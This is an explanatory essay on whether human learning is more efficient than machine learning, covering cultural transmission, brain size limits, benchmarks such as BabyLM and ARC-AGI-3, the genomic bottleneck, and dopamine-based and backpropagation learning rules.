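In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills were starving beside Cooper Creek in Australia. They ground up and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people lived on, but grew weaker even though they ate their fill. They had probably skipped preparation steps that remove an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the Yandruwandha, but lacked the knowledge of the plant that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations.

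The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses cases like this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) to argue that people owe their dominance mainly to accumulated culture. An individual could hardly work out how to prepare nardoo, because the harm from poor preparation comes slowly and no single step has a visible benefit, so it is safer to copy the whole procedure.

Children tend to copy what they are shown, even when they can see that some of it is unnecessary. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box, and included some unnecessary actions. When the box was transparent, making it visible which actions did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped those actions but the children still copied them. Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, takes this as a sign that evolution gave people a bias towards following instructions. This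 bias is a prior that makes children worse than chimpanzees at opening the box efficiently but far better at acquiring a culture, so whether it is good design depends on which of the two is the objective.

The cultural account makes "human" an unclear benchmark, because it could mean a newborn's learning architecture, an educated adult, or a whole society with its libraries. Cannell suggests imagining Einstein or von Neumann growing up in a village around 400 BC. He thinks either would at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. A modern physicist's achievements therefore don't measure what her brain could have learned alone, and a machine that outperforms her at physics may still have an inferior learning architecture if it has learned from more text.

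Psychologists' usual test subjects are also a narrow sample. *Understanding others' preferences* lists differences between societies in visual perception, spatial memory, arithmetic and cooperation, and *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that studies of tool use largely leave out children from outside Westernised, industrial societies. A score presented as "the human level" may therefore describe only the population tested, such as people in Leipzig.

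If human achievements come mostly from culture, an individual's learning architecture may be less impressive than those achievements suggest, which leaves more room for improvement. But the ability to absorb a culture is part of that architecture, and selection for it may improve learning in general. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatrans solved problems better, even though both groups lived in similar zoo conditions. This fits the idea that a species' long history of learning from others also makes its members better at solving problems alone, though the two species may differ for many other reasons.

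### Why aren't all people equally clever?

People differ a great deal in how fast they learn. In twin studies, genetic differences account for roughly half of the variation in intelligence test scores, and for a larger share in adults. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores, so brain size accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Some people therefore learn much better than others with a brain of about the same size, presumably on about the same amount of food. The average brain seems unlikely to be at the limit of what biology allows.

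One explanation is that everybody carries many slightly harmful mutations. Suppose each child has on average U new mutations that impair the brain, and selection removes a fraction s of such mutations in each generation. The average number per person, n, stops rising when losses equal gains, so sn = U and n = U/s. If U is 1 and s is 0.001, the average person carries 1,000 of them. Chance alone would give this number a standard deviation of about √1,000, or 32. Someone who carried 968 would be one standard deviation better off than average, and someone with none would be more than thirty standard deviations better off.

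Those figures are invented, but geneticists have found signs of this process, which they call mutation-selection balance. In *Genomic Analysis of Family Data Reveals Additional Genetic Effects on Intelligence and Personality*, David Hill and colleagues (2018) traced more than half of the genetic variation in intelligence to variants that standard tests of common variants largely miss. Such tests would largely miss harmful mutations, because selection keeps them rare.

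The effects of mutations would stop adding up long before a gain of thirty standard deviations, so that figure isn't literal. The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in *On the Genetic Architecture of Intelligence and Other Quantitative Traits* (2014) that large gains are still possible, because breeders have pushed traits in crops and farm animals far outside their original range. Such gains may also cause harm, as chickens bred to grow fast often have trouble walking.

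However, mutation-selection balance implies only that living people are imperfect copies of the human design. A perfect copy would still use the human learning rule. Differences between people also can't reveal flaws that everyone shares, including any that genetic drift spread through the whole species. And because test scores only rank people, they don't show whether a gifted student learns 10% more from each lesson than an average one or ten times as much, so they can't show how far the average brain is from the limit.

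### Food, birth and other people's skulls

One limit on the size of a human brain is the energy it needs. *In the Light of Evolution* reports that the brain uses 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons in both rodents and primates. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons uses 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, somewhat more than the usual estimates. Modern people have about 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain. Those neurons need another 360 kilocalories a day, which is probably more than a great ape could add to its intake on a raw diet. Herculano-Houzel thinks cooking made the later part of this growth possible, because cooked food yields more energy and takes less time to eat.

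Birth was another obstacle to larger brains. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes how the human brain roughly tripled in size over a few million years, even though this required disadvantageous changes to the female pelvis and babies born earlier in their development than those of other primates. Selection would hardly have favored brain growth despite these disadvantages unless bigger brains were still bringing benefits.

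Breeders can make the same trade-off on purpose. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, examined guppies from lines bred for large or small brains. Relative brain mass differed by more than 15% between the lines, and the large-brained fish had correspondingly more neurons. In earlier experiments the large-brained females did better on a learning test, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young. A well-fed guppy in a tank can tolerate those losses, and a machine doesn't have to digest food or be born. If the primate design was still improving with size when food and childbirth stopped its growth, a system without those limits could improve further by using the same design on a larger scale.

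This argument gives good reason to think that human ability is below the ceiling, but little reason to think that the human learning rule is, because a larger skull would have held a bigger brain with the same rule. Tight limits on brain size might even have improved the rule. When a brain can't grow, a mutation that gets more learning out of each neuron is one of the few ways left to become cleverer. Similarly, the need to fly seems to have favoured denser brains in birds.

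## Do people learn from less data than machines, and why?

If limited skull size pushed evolution to get more learning out of each neuron, people should need little experience to learn. Language looks like the clearest case. A child is fluent after hearing tens of millions of words, while a modern language model trains on tens of trillions. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) put the gap at about a millionfold.

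Sample efficiency can only be compared on the same skill, and a language model and a five-year-old don't end up with the same skills. The model can explain Portuguese contract law and write a sorting algorithm, which the child can't do. Nobody knows how many of the trillions of words in the model's training data go toward things a child also knows. A fairer comparison would give both learners the same amount of data and test them on the same thing.

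### Fifty million words

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, does this for grammar. Entrants train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The main test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The dogs by the gate bark" and "The dogs by the gate barks". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

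*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entries. The top scorer, GPT-BERT, picked the right sentence 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. A single person is right about 90% of the time, and the pooled answers of several people are right 96% of the time. Children have adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. So children do better with about half the data, which is a real advantage but far smaller than a million to one.

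The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Children learn to do this from few examples, so Noam Chomsky argued that they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can look like. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, scored 65% on a test of such constructions. It did hardly better than chance at forming questions, and it still failed after training on 50 million words.

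More text doesn't seem to solve the problem, at least on this scale. Bazin and colleagues found that models do much of their learning in the first 10 million words. With 100 million, they score about the same on the constructions they already handled and not much better on those they got wrong. Training on the kind of language children hear doesn't seem to solve it either. Parents speak to children in short, clear sentences, which might make learning easier, but a model trained on transcripts of talk with children scored the same on BLiMP as one trained on as much Wikipedia text. Either children get something out of such talk that these models can't, or the talk isn't why children learn so quickly.

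Some of the contest's rules favor the machines. A child hears each sentence once, but models could train on the same text any number of times in the first two rounds, and up to ten times since 2025. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the contest also sets no limit on computation. GPT-BERT comes from one of the rounds with unlimited passes, and a third of its training text was Cosmopedia, a collection written by a far larger language model. However, most entries learn from text alone and never see a dog or a gate, which puts them at a disadvantage. For the 2026 round, BabyLM has included paired images and text in the main tracks and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

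Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tried giving the model a better prior instead of more text. They trained it on invented "languages" that contain no words. Each language comes from a small random network of 8 to 32 nodes, each holding a number between −1 and 1. A node updates its number from those of a few others, using a randomly chosen equation and a little noise. Some nodes update at every step and others only at every second, fourth or eighth, which produces long-range patterns like those in real text. The computer reads eight of the nodes as on or off, and these eight bits make one character.

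The model never meets the same invented language twice, so memorising is useless. It has to work out the rules from the characters so far. If ℓ stands for a possible language, the ideal prediction is

p(next | so far) = Σ p(next | so far, ℓ) × p(ℓ | so far),

which means that every possible language makes a prediction, and each counts in proportion to how well it explains the text up to that point. As the text grows longer, fewer languages remain plausible and the prediction sharpens.

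After 150 billion characters of this, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich froze the model's 300 million parameters and gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. A model that treats every byte as equally likely needs eight bits to encode each one. After a million bytes, this model needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. A million bytes of English is about 200,000 words, roughly what a child hears in a week. The same frozen model also learned to count when shown numerals, and it predicted which numbers are prime better than a rule based only on how primes become rarer as numbers get larger.

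This is good evidence that a prior with no words in it can greatly speed up language learning. It isn't evidence that the model knows English after a week, because predicting the next byte is very different from holding a conversation, and nobody has reported whether the model can form a question. Its window ends at a million bytes, where it still predicts Wikipedia less well than models trained on trillions of words. The figures for different languages aren't comparable, because a Hindi or Japanese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. Real language also influenced the prior, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings for their random networks according to how well the model then did on real text. If natural selection shaped the human prior, it would have worked in much the same way.

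### Go and Atari

It is easier to compare people and machines at equal skill in games, because winning measures both in the same way. *Brain Efficiency* compares the number of Go games each needs, and seems to show that machines can learn from as few as people do. Cannell assumes that a professional plays 4,000 games a year for ten years, 40,000 in all. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, needed about 400,000. Its successor AlphaZero, he writes, matched human champions after 40,000.

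The last number looks like a mistake. Cannell multiplies 100,000 updates by 4,000 positions each and gets 4 million positions, but the product is 400 million, or 4 million games at his rate of 100 positions per game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, by AlphaZero's designers (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), reports 21 million games of Go over 700,000 training steps. After 165,000 steps, AlphaZero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee. If the games came at a steady rate, that took about 5 million of them, which is close to the corrected figure and about 125 times a professional's total.

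AlphaZero began with only the rules, whereas a professional player has teachers, books and centuries of recorded games. But it ran 800 simulations before every move it made in training, and Cannell accepts that people learn much more from each position they imagine. He estimates that chips run about a million times faster than neurons, so a machine that learned as much per step as a person should fit ten years of practice into five minutes. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero took eight hours to surpass AlphaGo, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games.

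A few years later, in a simpler setting, machines matched people given about the same amount of real experience. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Weirui Ye and colleagues gave their program EfficientZero two hours with each of 26 Atari games. Its median score was 109%, on a scale where random play scores zero and a human tester with about two hours' practice scores 100%. DeepMind's earlier Atari system needed about 500 times as much play to do as well. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and rehearses inside it, so it makes up for scarce experience with a lot of computation. In *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), Max Schwarzer and colleagues got superhuman average scores from the same two hours without this rehearsal, largely by using a bigger network and learning from each stored frame many more times.

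The human testers, however, already knew that ladders are for climbing and that falling on spikes is bad. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this kind of knowledge helps. They redrew a simple game so that its objects no longer looked familiar, but kept the rules the same. People who played the original finished it in about two minutes, while a separate group who played the redrawn version took more than twenty. Some of what looks like fast human learning is therefore knowledge people already had, whether from their genes or from their childhoods.

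### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation tried to strip out such knowledge in ARC-AGI-3, a test it released in March 2026. The test consists of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. People can solve all of the games.

The test penalizes wasted actions. If a strong human player needed *h* actions to finish a level the first time they played the game, and the machine needs *a* actions, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Pressing buttons at random scores almost nothing, even if it eventually reaches the exit.

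When the test came out, the best model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If Astra finished every level and needed the same proportion of extra actions on each, 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human reference. It could also have got the same score by matching people on most levels and failing the rest.

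Both scores come from the same model, run with different *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The higher one comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material it has in view when it chooses a move. Managing context matters here because the player has to remember things like what a button did forty moves ago. Poor record-keeping, rather than slow learning, probably caused much of the shortfall at 62.7%.

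The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing one company's model with another's. It is less obviously right for comparing machines with people, because a human player uses her own memory rather than someone else's. The 99.9% figure is the better measure of whether any machine can learn an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a good human player, and by that measure one can.

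That result is strong evidence against the idea that machines always need more experience than people, especially since the test's makers built it to expose that gap. But it does little to explain why either learner is quick. The score counts only actions inside the game, so it leaves out whatever Astra had read or practised beforehand, as well as the human player's decades of handling objects. Because the score is capped, it also can't show whether a machine might learn such games far faster than people do.

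### What should count as data?

The comparisons so far have counted words, games and button presses, but a person takes in far more than that. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* treats experience as a series of glances, five per second, each with about a million pixels that compress to a tenth of a bit each. This comes to 500,000 bits per second. The paper counts each word as about 10 bits.

People and machines can also be compared by how much computation they use. Cannell's figures for synapses imply that a brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A token is a word or part of a word, and four tokens make up about three words.

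The next table applies these rates to four learners. The small model resembles a BabyLM entry, with 100 million parameters and ten passes through its text. The large model is made up but realistic, with 200 billion parameters. The five-year-old is awake half the time and the twenty-year-old two-thirds of the time, and both hear 10 million words a year.

| Learner | Words | Bits of input | Operations |
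|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old | 50 million | 4 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10²² to 2 × 10²³ |
| Small model | 100 million | 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Twenty-year-old | 200 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ |
| Large model | 20 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

The twenty-year-old needs a hundred-thousandth as many words as the large model and perhaps a hundredth as much calculation, but takes in roughly as many bits of input. The child needs half as many words as the small model, but takes in 40,000 times as many bits and does at least 20,000 times as much calculation. The small model is therefore much more efficient on two of the three measures, though its grammar is slightly worse and it has learned nothing else, while the child has also learned to walk and to recognise people.

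These numbers are rough, especially the bits. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second down the optic nerve. At that rate, the twenty-year-old has used twenty times as much data as the large model. But in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculate that people process only about 10 bits a second in activities from typing to speed-solving a Rubik's cube. At that rate, the model has used nearly 50,000 times as much data as the person. The comparison of calculation could also reverse. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith allows for as many as 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would mean the twenty-year-old has done twice as much calculation as the large model.

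Cannell uses the bits to explain why language models need so many words. He says GPT has to learn what words mean without first having learned about the world they refer to. But blind children, who miss nearly all the visual bits, acquire language much as sighted children do, and even use words like "look" and "see" sensibly, as Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found in *Language and Experience* (1985). So most of those 4 × 10¹³ bits can't be what makes a five-year-old good at grammar. They may matter a great deal for other skills, such as driving, which a teenager learns in ten hours after sixteen years of watching things move.

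In vision, whether people learn from less data than machines depends largely on whether we count images or labels. The standard image-recognition test, ImageNet, supplies about a million labelled pictures. Cannell points out that a person who takes in one image a second has seen a billion by the age of 32, almost none of them labelled, so the person has seen far more images than the machine but far fewer labels. By 2021, a program could match a trained human with about 100 labelled pictures per category, though it went through them several times. Cannell thinks a person might need a month of full-time study to do the same.

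### Did evolution do the pretraining?

People learn some skills from strikingly few words, lessons or labels. One popular explanation compares evolution to *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text before a shorter phase fits it for particular jobs. On this view, hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the genome, and a child only finishes the training. People would then not be sample-efficient at all, because their training data would include their ancestors' experience.

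The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that much animal behaviour comes from wiring in the genome and owes little to clever learning rules. A squirrel can jump from tree to tree within months of birth, a foal walks within hours, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. None of them has had time to learn these skills by trial and error.

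Human infants seem to start with something looser, a broad readiness for faces and speech that experience then narrows. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes how six-month-olds can tell monkeys' faces apart as well as people's, but lose this ability with monkeys by nine months. Over roughly the same period, babies get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of others. Their bodies may also help them learn. Newborns are short-sighted and their muscles work in linked groups, so they have less to see and fewer movements to try until they have mastered the basics.

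Current AI systems get a comparable head start from their engineers. Dupoux and colleagues note that people collect the data, choose the order of training and write the reward functions, and that the model learns essentially nothing more once it is in use. They propose a system with two loops. In the inner loop, the system learns over a lifetime by watching and acting. The outer loop, modelled on evolution, adjusts the state in which each lifetime begins and the controller that switches between watching and acting. This is still a plan, and its success will depend on whether the outer loop finds anything better than the engineers' own choices.

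### What fits through a genome

Evolution can only have done the pretraining if the results fit through the genomic bottleneck, the human genome's limit of 750 megabytes. Zador worked out how tight that is. Suppose the brain has 100 billion neurons and each connects to 1,000 others. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little over 100 billion. A full wiring list then needs

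10¹¹ × 1,000 × 37 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, before a single connection has been given a strength. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections, so its genome could hold the complete list with plenty of room to spare.

At two bytes per parameter, the large model in the table fills 400 gigabytes, over 500 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body. So if pretraining means filling in billions of connection strengths from experience, evolution can't have done it for people. Evolution can pass on something closer to what engineers contribute: an architecture, a learning rule, a reward function and a rough plan of what connects to what.

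A rough plan can help a lot, though. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A big network does the task, such as recognising pictures, and a small one acts as its genome. The small network receives the labels of any two neurons in the big network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. If a layer joins 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others, it has a million connections, but ten binary digits are enough to label each neuron, so a small network with a few thousand parameters can generate them all. It can't get every connection right, so it has to find regularities, such as "neurons with similar labels connect strongly".

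In each round, the small network builds a big one, the big one learns the task, and the small one then changes to produce a better starting point for the next round. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard designs by orders of magnitude this way, and before seeing any examples, the newly built networks sometimes performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. They also learned new tasks faster on harder problems, though not on simple ones. Compression seems to discard detail that suits only one task and keep what is useful for many.

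This makes it plausible that a small genome could carry a powerful prior, but it doesn't show that the human genome does. The compression is far milder than the 600,000-fold compression in Zador's calculation. The small network is also trained by gradient descent, the method used to train ordinary neural networks, which calculates how every parameter should change. Natural selection works with much less information, because it depends only on which animals leave more offspring.

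A second way around the bottleneck is for the genome to store a recipe for practice material and let the brain train on it. In the experiment with invented languages, the rules for generating the languages fit on a page, but the model trained on them has 300 million parameters, or about 600 megabytes at two bytes each. Brains do something similar. Before a mouse opens its eyes, waves of activity sweep across its retina. Xinxin Ge, Michael Crair and colleagues reported in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow* (2021) that for a time these waves resemble the flow of the scene when the mouse runs forward, and that disrupting them leaves the visual system worse at detecting the direction of movement.

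### Learning what evolution never saw

Sutskever accepts much of this. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he says that evolution probably gave people a great deal for vision, hearing and movement. He thinks that as a five-year-old who loved cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive, even though he had spent most of his life until then in his parents' house. Robots can become dexterous after enormous amounts of practice in simulation, but teaching one a new skill in the real world as fast as a person learns it still seemed to him far out of reach.

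Sutskever objects that people also quickly learn skills such as algebra and Python, which their ancestors never needed and evolution can't have specifically prepared them for. If people learn these quickly and reliably too, he says, the most likely reason is that they "might have just better machine learning, period". He describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to have the better career. He compares today's models to a more extreme version of the first student.

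The argument is strong against a complicated prior, which would need a detailed inborn theory of each subject, but weaker against a simple, general one. The model that trained on invented languages had no inborn arithmetic, but it learned to count and to judge sums from a prior about how sequences tend to behave. An expectation that the world has reusable parts and hidden causes could help with both climbing and algebra, and it might take up very little of a genome. A prior that general is hard to separate from the learning rule.

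Mathematics and programming are also less new to the brain than they seem. People invented both, and kept the notations and methods that other people could learn. Teachers who already understand them present them in a sensible order. Even so, school mathematics takes most children about 2,000 hours of lessons, and many leave unable to divide fractions. The student who learns to program in 100 hours already has about twenty years of experience with language and logic, and is probably much more talented than average. Sutskever's example is one such classmate, and nobody has measured how much practice a typical adult and a current model each need to learn the same new piece of mathematics.

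The models' own history is a better argument for his side. They also start with a vast amount of earlier experience, including far more mathematics than any student has seen, yet in late 2025 they still needed every competition problem their makers could find. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this weakness has since shrunk, at least in small games. Sutskever also raises the possibility that human neurons do more calculation than people think. If so, the twenty-year-old's advantage in the last column of the table would shrink or disappear, and some of what looks like a better learning rule would actually be greater computing power. He believes there is a principle behind human learning that machines could use, and told Patel that he has opinions about what it is but isn't free to discuss them.

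## Are the brain's learning rules better than engineered ones?

Sutskever's principle, if it exists, would be part of the brain's learning rule, which nobody can write down in full. But neuroscientists have a good candidate for the part that learns to predict reward, and it closely resembles a rule engineers were already using.

### Learning from surprise

A thirsty monkey sees a light come on, waits a moment and gets a sip of juice. It could wait for the juice and then work out what led to it, but it would have to remember everything that happened beforehand. In *temporal-difference learning*, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s, the learner compares each prediction with the one it makes a moment later. The *temporal-difference error* is

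δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V is the value function's estimate for a situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that things are going better than expected, so the learner raises V(now) by some fraction of δ. A negative δ lowers it.

Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the learner corrects half of each error. All value estimates start at zero. The light comes on at random times, so the estimate for the moment before it never rises above zero. The table gives δ at three points in a trial.

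| Trial | Light comes on | Wait begins | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, but no juice comes | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

In the first trial, the juice is a complete surprise, and it raises the value of waiting to 0.5. In the second, the start of the wait is already worth 0.9 × 0.5, which is more than expected, so the light gains some value too. Eventually the juice is fully expected and the only surprise is the light.

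*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes dopamine neurons in monkeys that fire in nearly this pattern. Before training, most of the neurons fired a burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, their firing fell well below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due. The rule also explains *blocking*. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and a sound is then played with the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the food is no longer a surprise.

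Later work made the match more exact. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, monkeys' dopamine neurons tracked the size of the error throughout a multi-step task in which the expected sum of future rewards rose and then fell. Engineers use the same calculation, which *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* calls a cornerstone of most practical successes in reinforcement learning. If this is how the brain learns about reward, the rule gives people no advantage over a machine, because a programming student can write it in a few lines of code.

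### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

In 2017 AI researchers improved the rule by having programs predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, then looked for the same kind of prediction in mice. It requires only a small change to the rule, in which some predictors learn more from good surprises than from bad ones and others do the opposite. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10 with equal probability. A predictor that gives both kinds of surprise equal weight settles at 5. If it gives good surprises three times the weight, it settles at 7.5, where the weighted good surprise, 3 × (10 − 7.5), equals the bad one, 7.5 − 0. With the weights reversed, it settles at 2.5.

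Mice received drops of liquid in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. The older theory predicts that a medium drop will make all the dopamine neurons respond in the same direction, either above or below their normal firing rate. But when the drop was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 cells fired above their normal rate and 10 fired below it. Cells that responded more steeply to larger-than-expected drops also tended to need a larger drop before they fired above their normal rate, as the newer theory predicts. Forty cells is a small sample, but *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in part of the monkey cortex.

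Dabney and colleagues say that distributional learning can at least double the performance of artificial agents, partly because it helps the network form more useful internal representations of its input. This improvement seems to have evolved in the brain long before engineers discovered it, and they did so without copying the brain.

### Looking backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rival to the temporal-difference theory of dopamine. On this theory, an animal waits for something important to happen, such as getting juice, and then searches its memory for the cause. It checks whether a light, for example, came before the juice more often than chance would explain. In the usual experiments, the resulting dopamine activity looks like temporal-difference learning. Rewards are rare and possible cues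 are common, so looking back from each reward takes less work than making a prediction from every cue.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, on average every 12 seconds. Under temporal-difference learning, the dopamine response should shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place and the drops surprise them less, but it grew in every animal. In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a sound and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. The response to the sound should weaken because a more distant reward is worth less, but it hardly changed, even though the mice learned the new timing quickly.

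The dispute is still open. If learning works as the table above shows, surprise should move backwards through the wait as an animal learns. Jeong and colleagues did not find this, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported it in mice the same year. Qian and colleagues later found that extra rewards weaken a learned association more when they arrive without any cue, and took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues in response that mice may treat different cues for the same reward as one cue, in which case both theories fit the finding. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* supports a third account, in which the brain still computes prediction errors but bases them on beliefs about a hidden state of the world. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate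 and Costa (2026) call the standard theory one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though "not without controversy".

The backward-looking theory would give the brain an advantage. In simulations by Jeong and colleagues, their rule learned which events cause which over delays that differed a hundredfold. The usual temporal-difference models cope badly with such a range because they need a separate step for each slice of time. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount an animal learns from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse should therefore learn about as much from an hour with six pairings of sound and sugar as from an hour with sixty. Over a 20-fold range of spacings, learning depended on the total time in training and not on the number of examples, so a mouse's sample efficiency depends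 heavily on how far apart the experimenter spaces the samples.

### Which connection was to blame?

A prediction error shows how wrong a prediction was, but not which of the brain's trillions of connections to change, a difficulty known as the *credit assignment* problem. Dopamine reaches large areas of the brain at once, so it can't specify a different change for each connection. A network with only one such broadcast signal could make small random changes and keep those that coincided with better results. But when a million connections change together, the effect of each one is hard to distinguish from the rest, and the network needs something like a million trials to separate them.

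Artificial networks solve this with *backpropagation*, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made popular in 1986. The network produces an answer, compares it with the right one, and works backwards through its layers. Let dⱼ be the amount by which the error would grow if the input to neuron j rose slightly. For an earlier neuron i,

dᵢ = f′ᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼdⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from i to j and f′ᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds to a small change in its own input. Each neuron's share of the blame thus comes from the neurons it feeds, in proportion to its influence on them. The connection from i to j then changes by −η × aᵢ × dⱼ, where aᵢ is the activity of neuron i and η sets the size of the step. Working backwards takes only about twice as much calculation as producing the answer, however many connections there are.

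It is hard to see how neurons could do this. Signals travel one way along an axon, so the blame would need a separate return route whose connections had the same strengths as the forward ones. The network would also have to keep its original activity while the blame came back. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild, who thinks AI is a useful provisional model of human learning, concedes in *The New Associationism* (2026) that AI's learning algorithms have "no known biological implementation".

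The backward connections may not have to match the forward ones exactly. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in *Random Synaptic Feedback Weights Support Error Backpropagation for Deep Learning* (2016) that a network can learn even if its backward connections are random, because the forward ones gradually come to agree with them. Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found in 2018 that this method and its relatives did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. Some evidence suggests that the brain sends individual neurons their own teaching signals. In a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni and colleagues trained mice to control a display with a few selected neurons, some of which had to become more active and others less. The incoming branches of the two groups received different signals, which a single signal broadcast to all the neurons would not explain.

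### Settling before learning

In *Inferring Neural Activity Before Plasticity as a Foundation for Learning Beyond Backpropagation* (2024), Yuhang Song and colleagues argue that the brain uses a different rule from backpropagation, called *prospective configuration*, that is better in some respects. Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon whenever it sees a river. One day the bear has an injured ear and can't hear the water, but it smells the salmon as strongly as ever. It should change what it expects to hear but still expect to smell salmon.

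Suppose the sight of the river excites a middle neuron, which feeds one neuron that predicts sound and another that predicts smell, and all three connections have a strength of 1. Backpropagation weakens both the connection to sound and the shared connection from the river. With η at 0.1, the expected sound drops from 1 to 0.81 and the expected smell from 1 to 0.9, so the bear's prediction of smell, which was correct, becomes less accurate.

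In prospective configuration, the neurons first settle into a compromise between what the bear expects at the river and what it senses, and only then do the connections change. The middle neuron settles at two-thirds. The shared connection weakens slightly, but the connection to smell strengthens to compensate. The expected sound falls to 0.92 and the expected smell only to 0.99. For each unit of expected sound lost, prospective configuration loses 0.16 units of expected smell, compared with 0.53 for backpropagation.

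Song and colleagues report that their method learns faster than backpropagation when examples come one at a time, when data are scarce and when the task keeps changing, conditions that animals usually face. It also reproduced several patterns in human and animal learning. But they tested it on fairly small networks, and on an ordinary computer the network needs many rounds of calculation to settle for each example. A brain might settle with little delay because all its neurons work at once. The method could therefore be better than backpropagation for brains but not for data centres.

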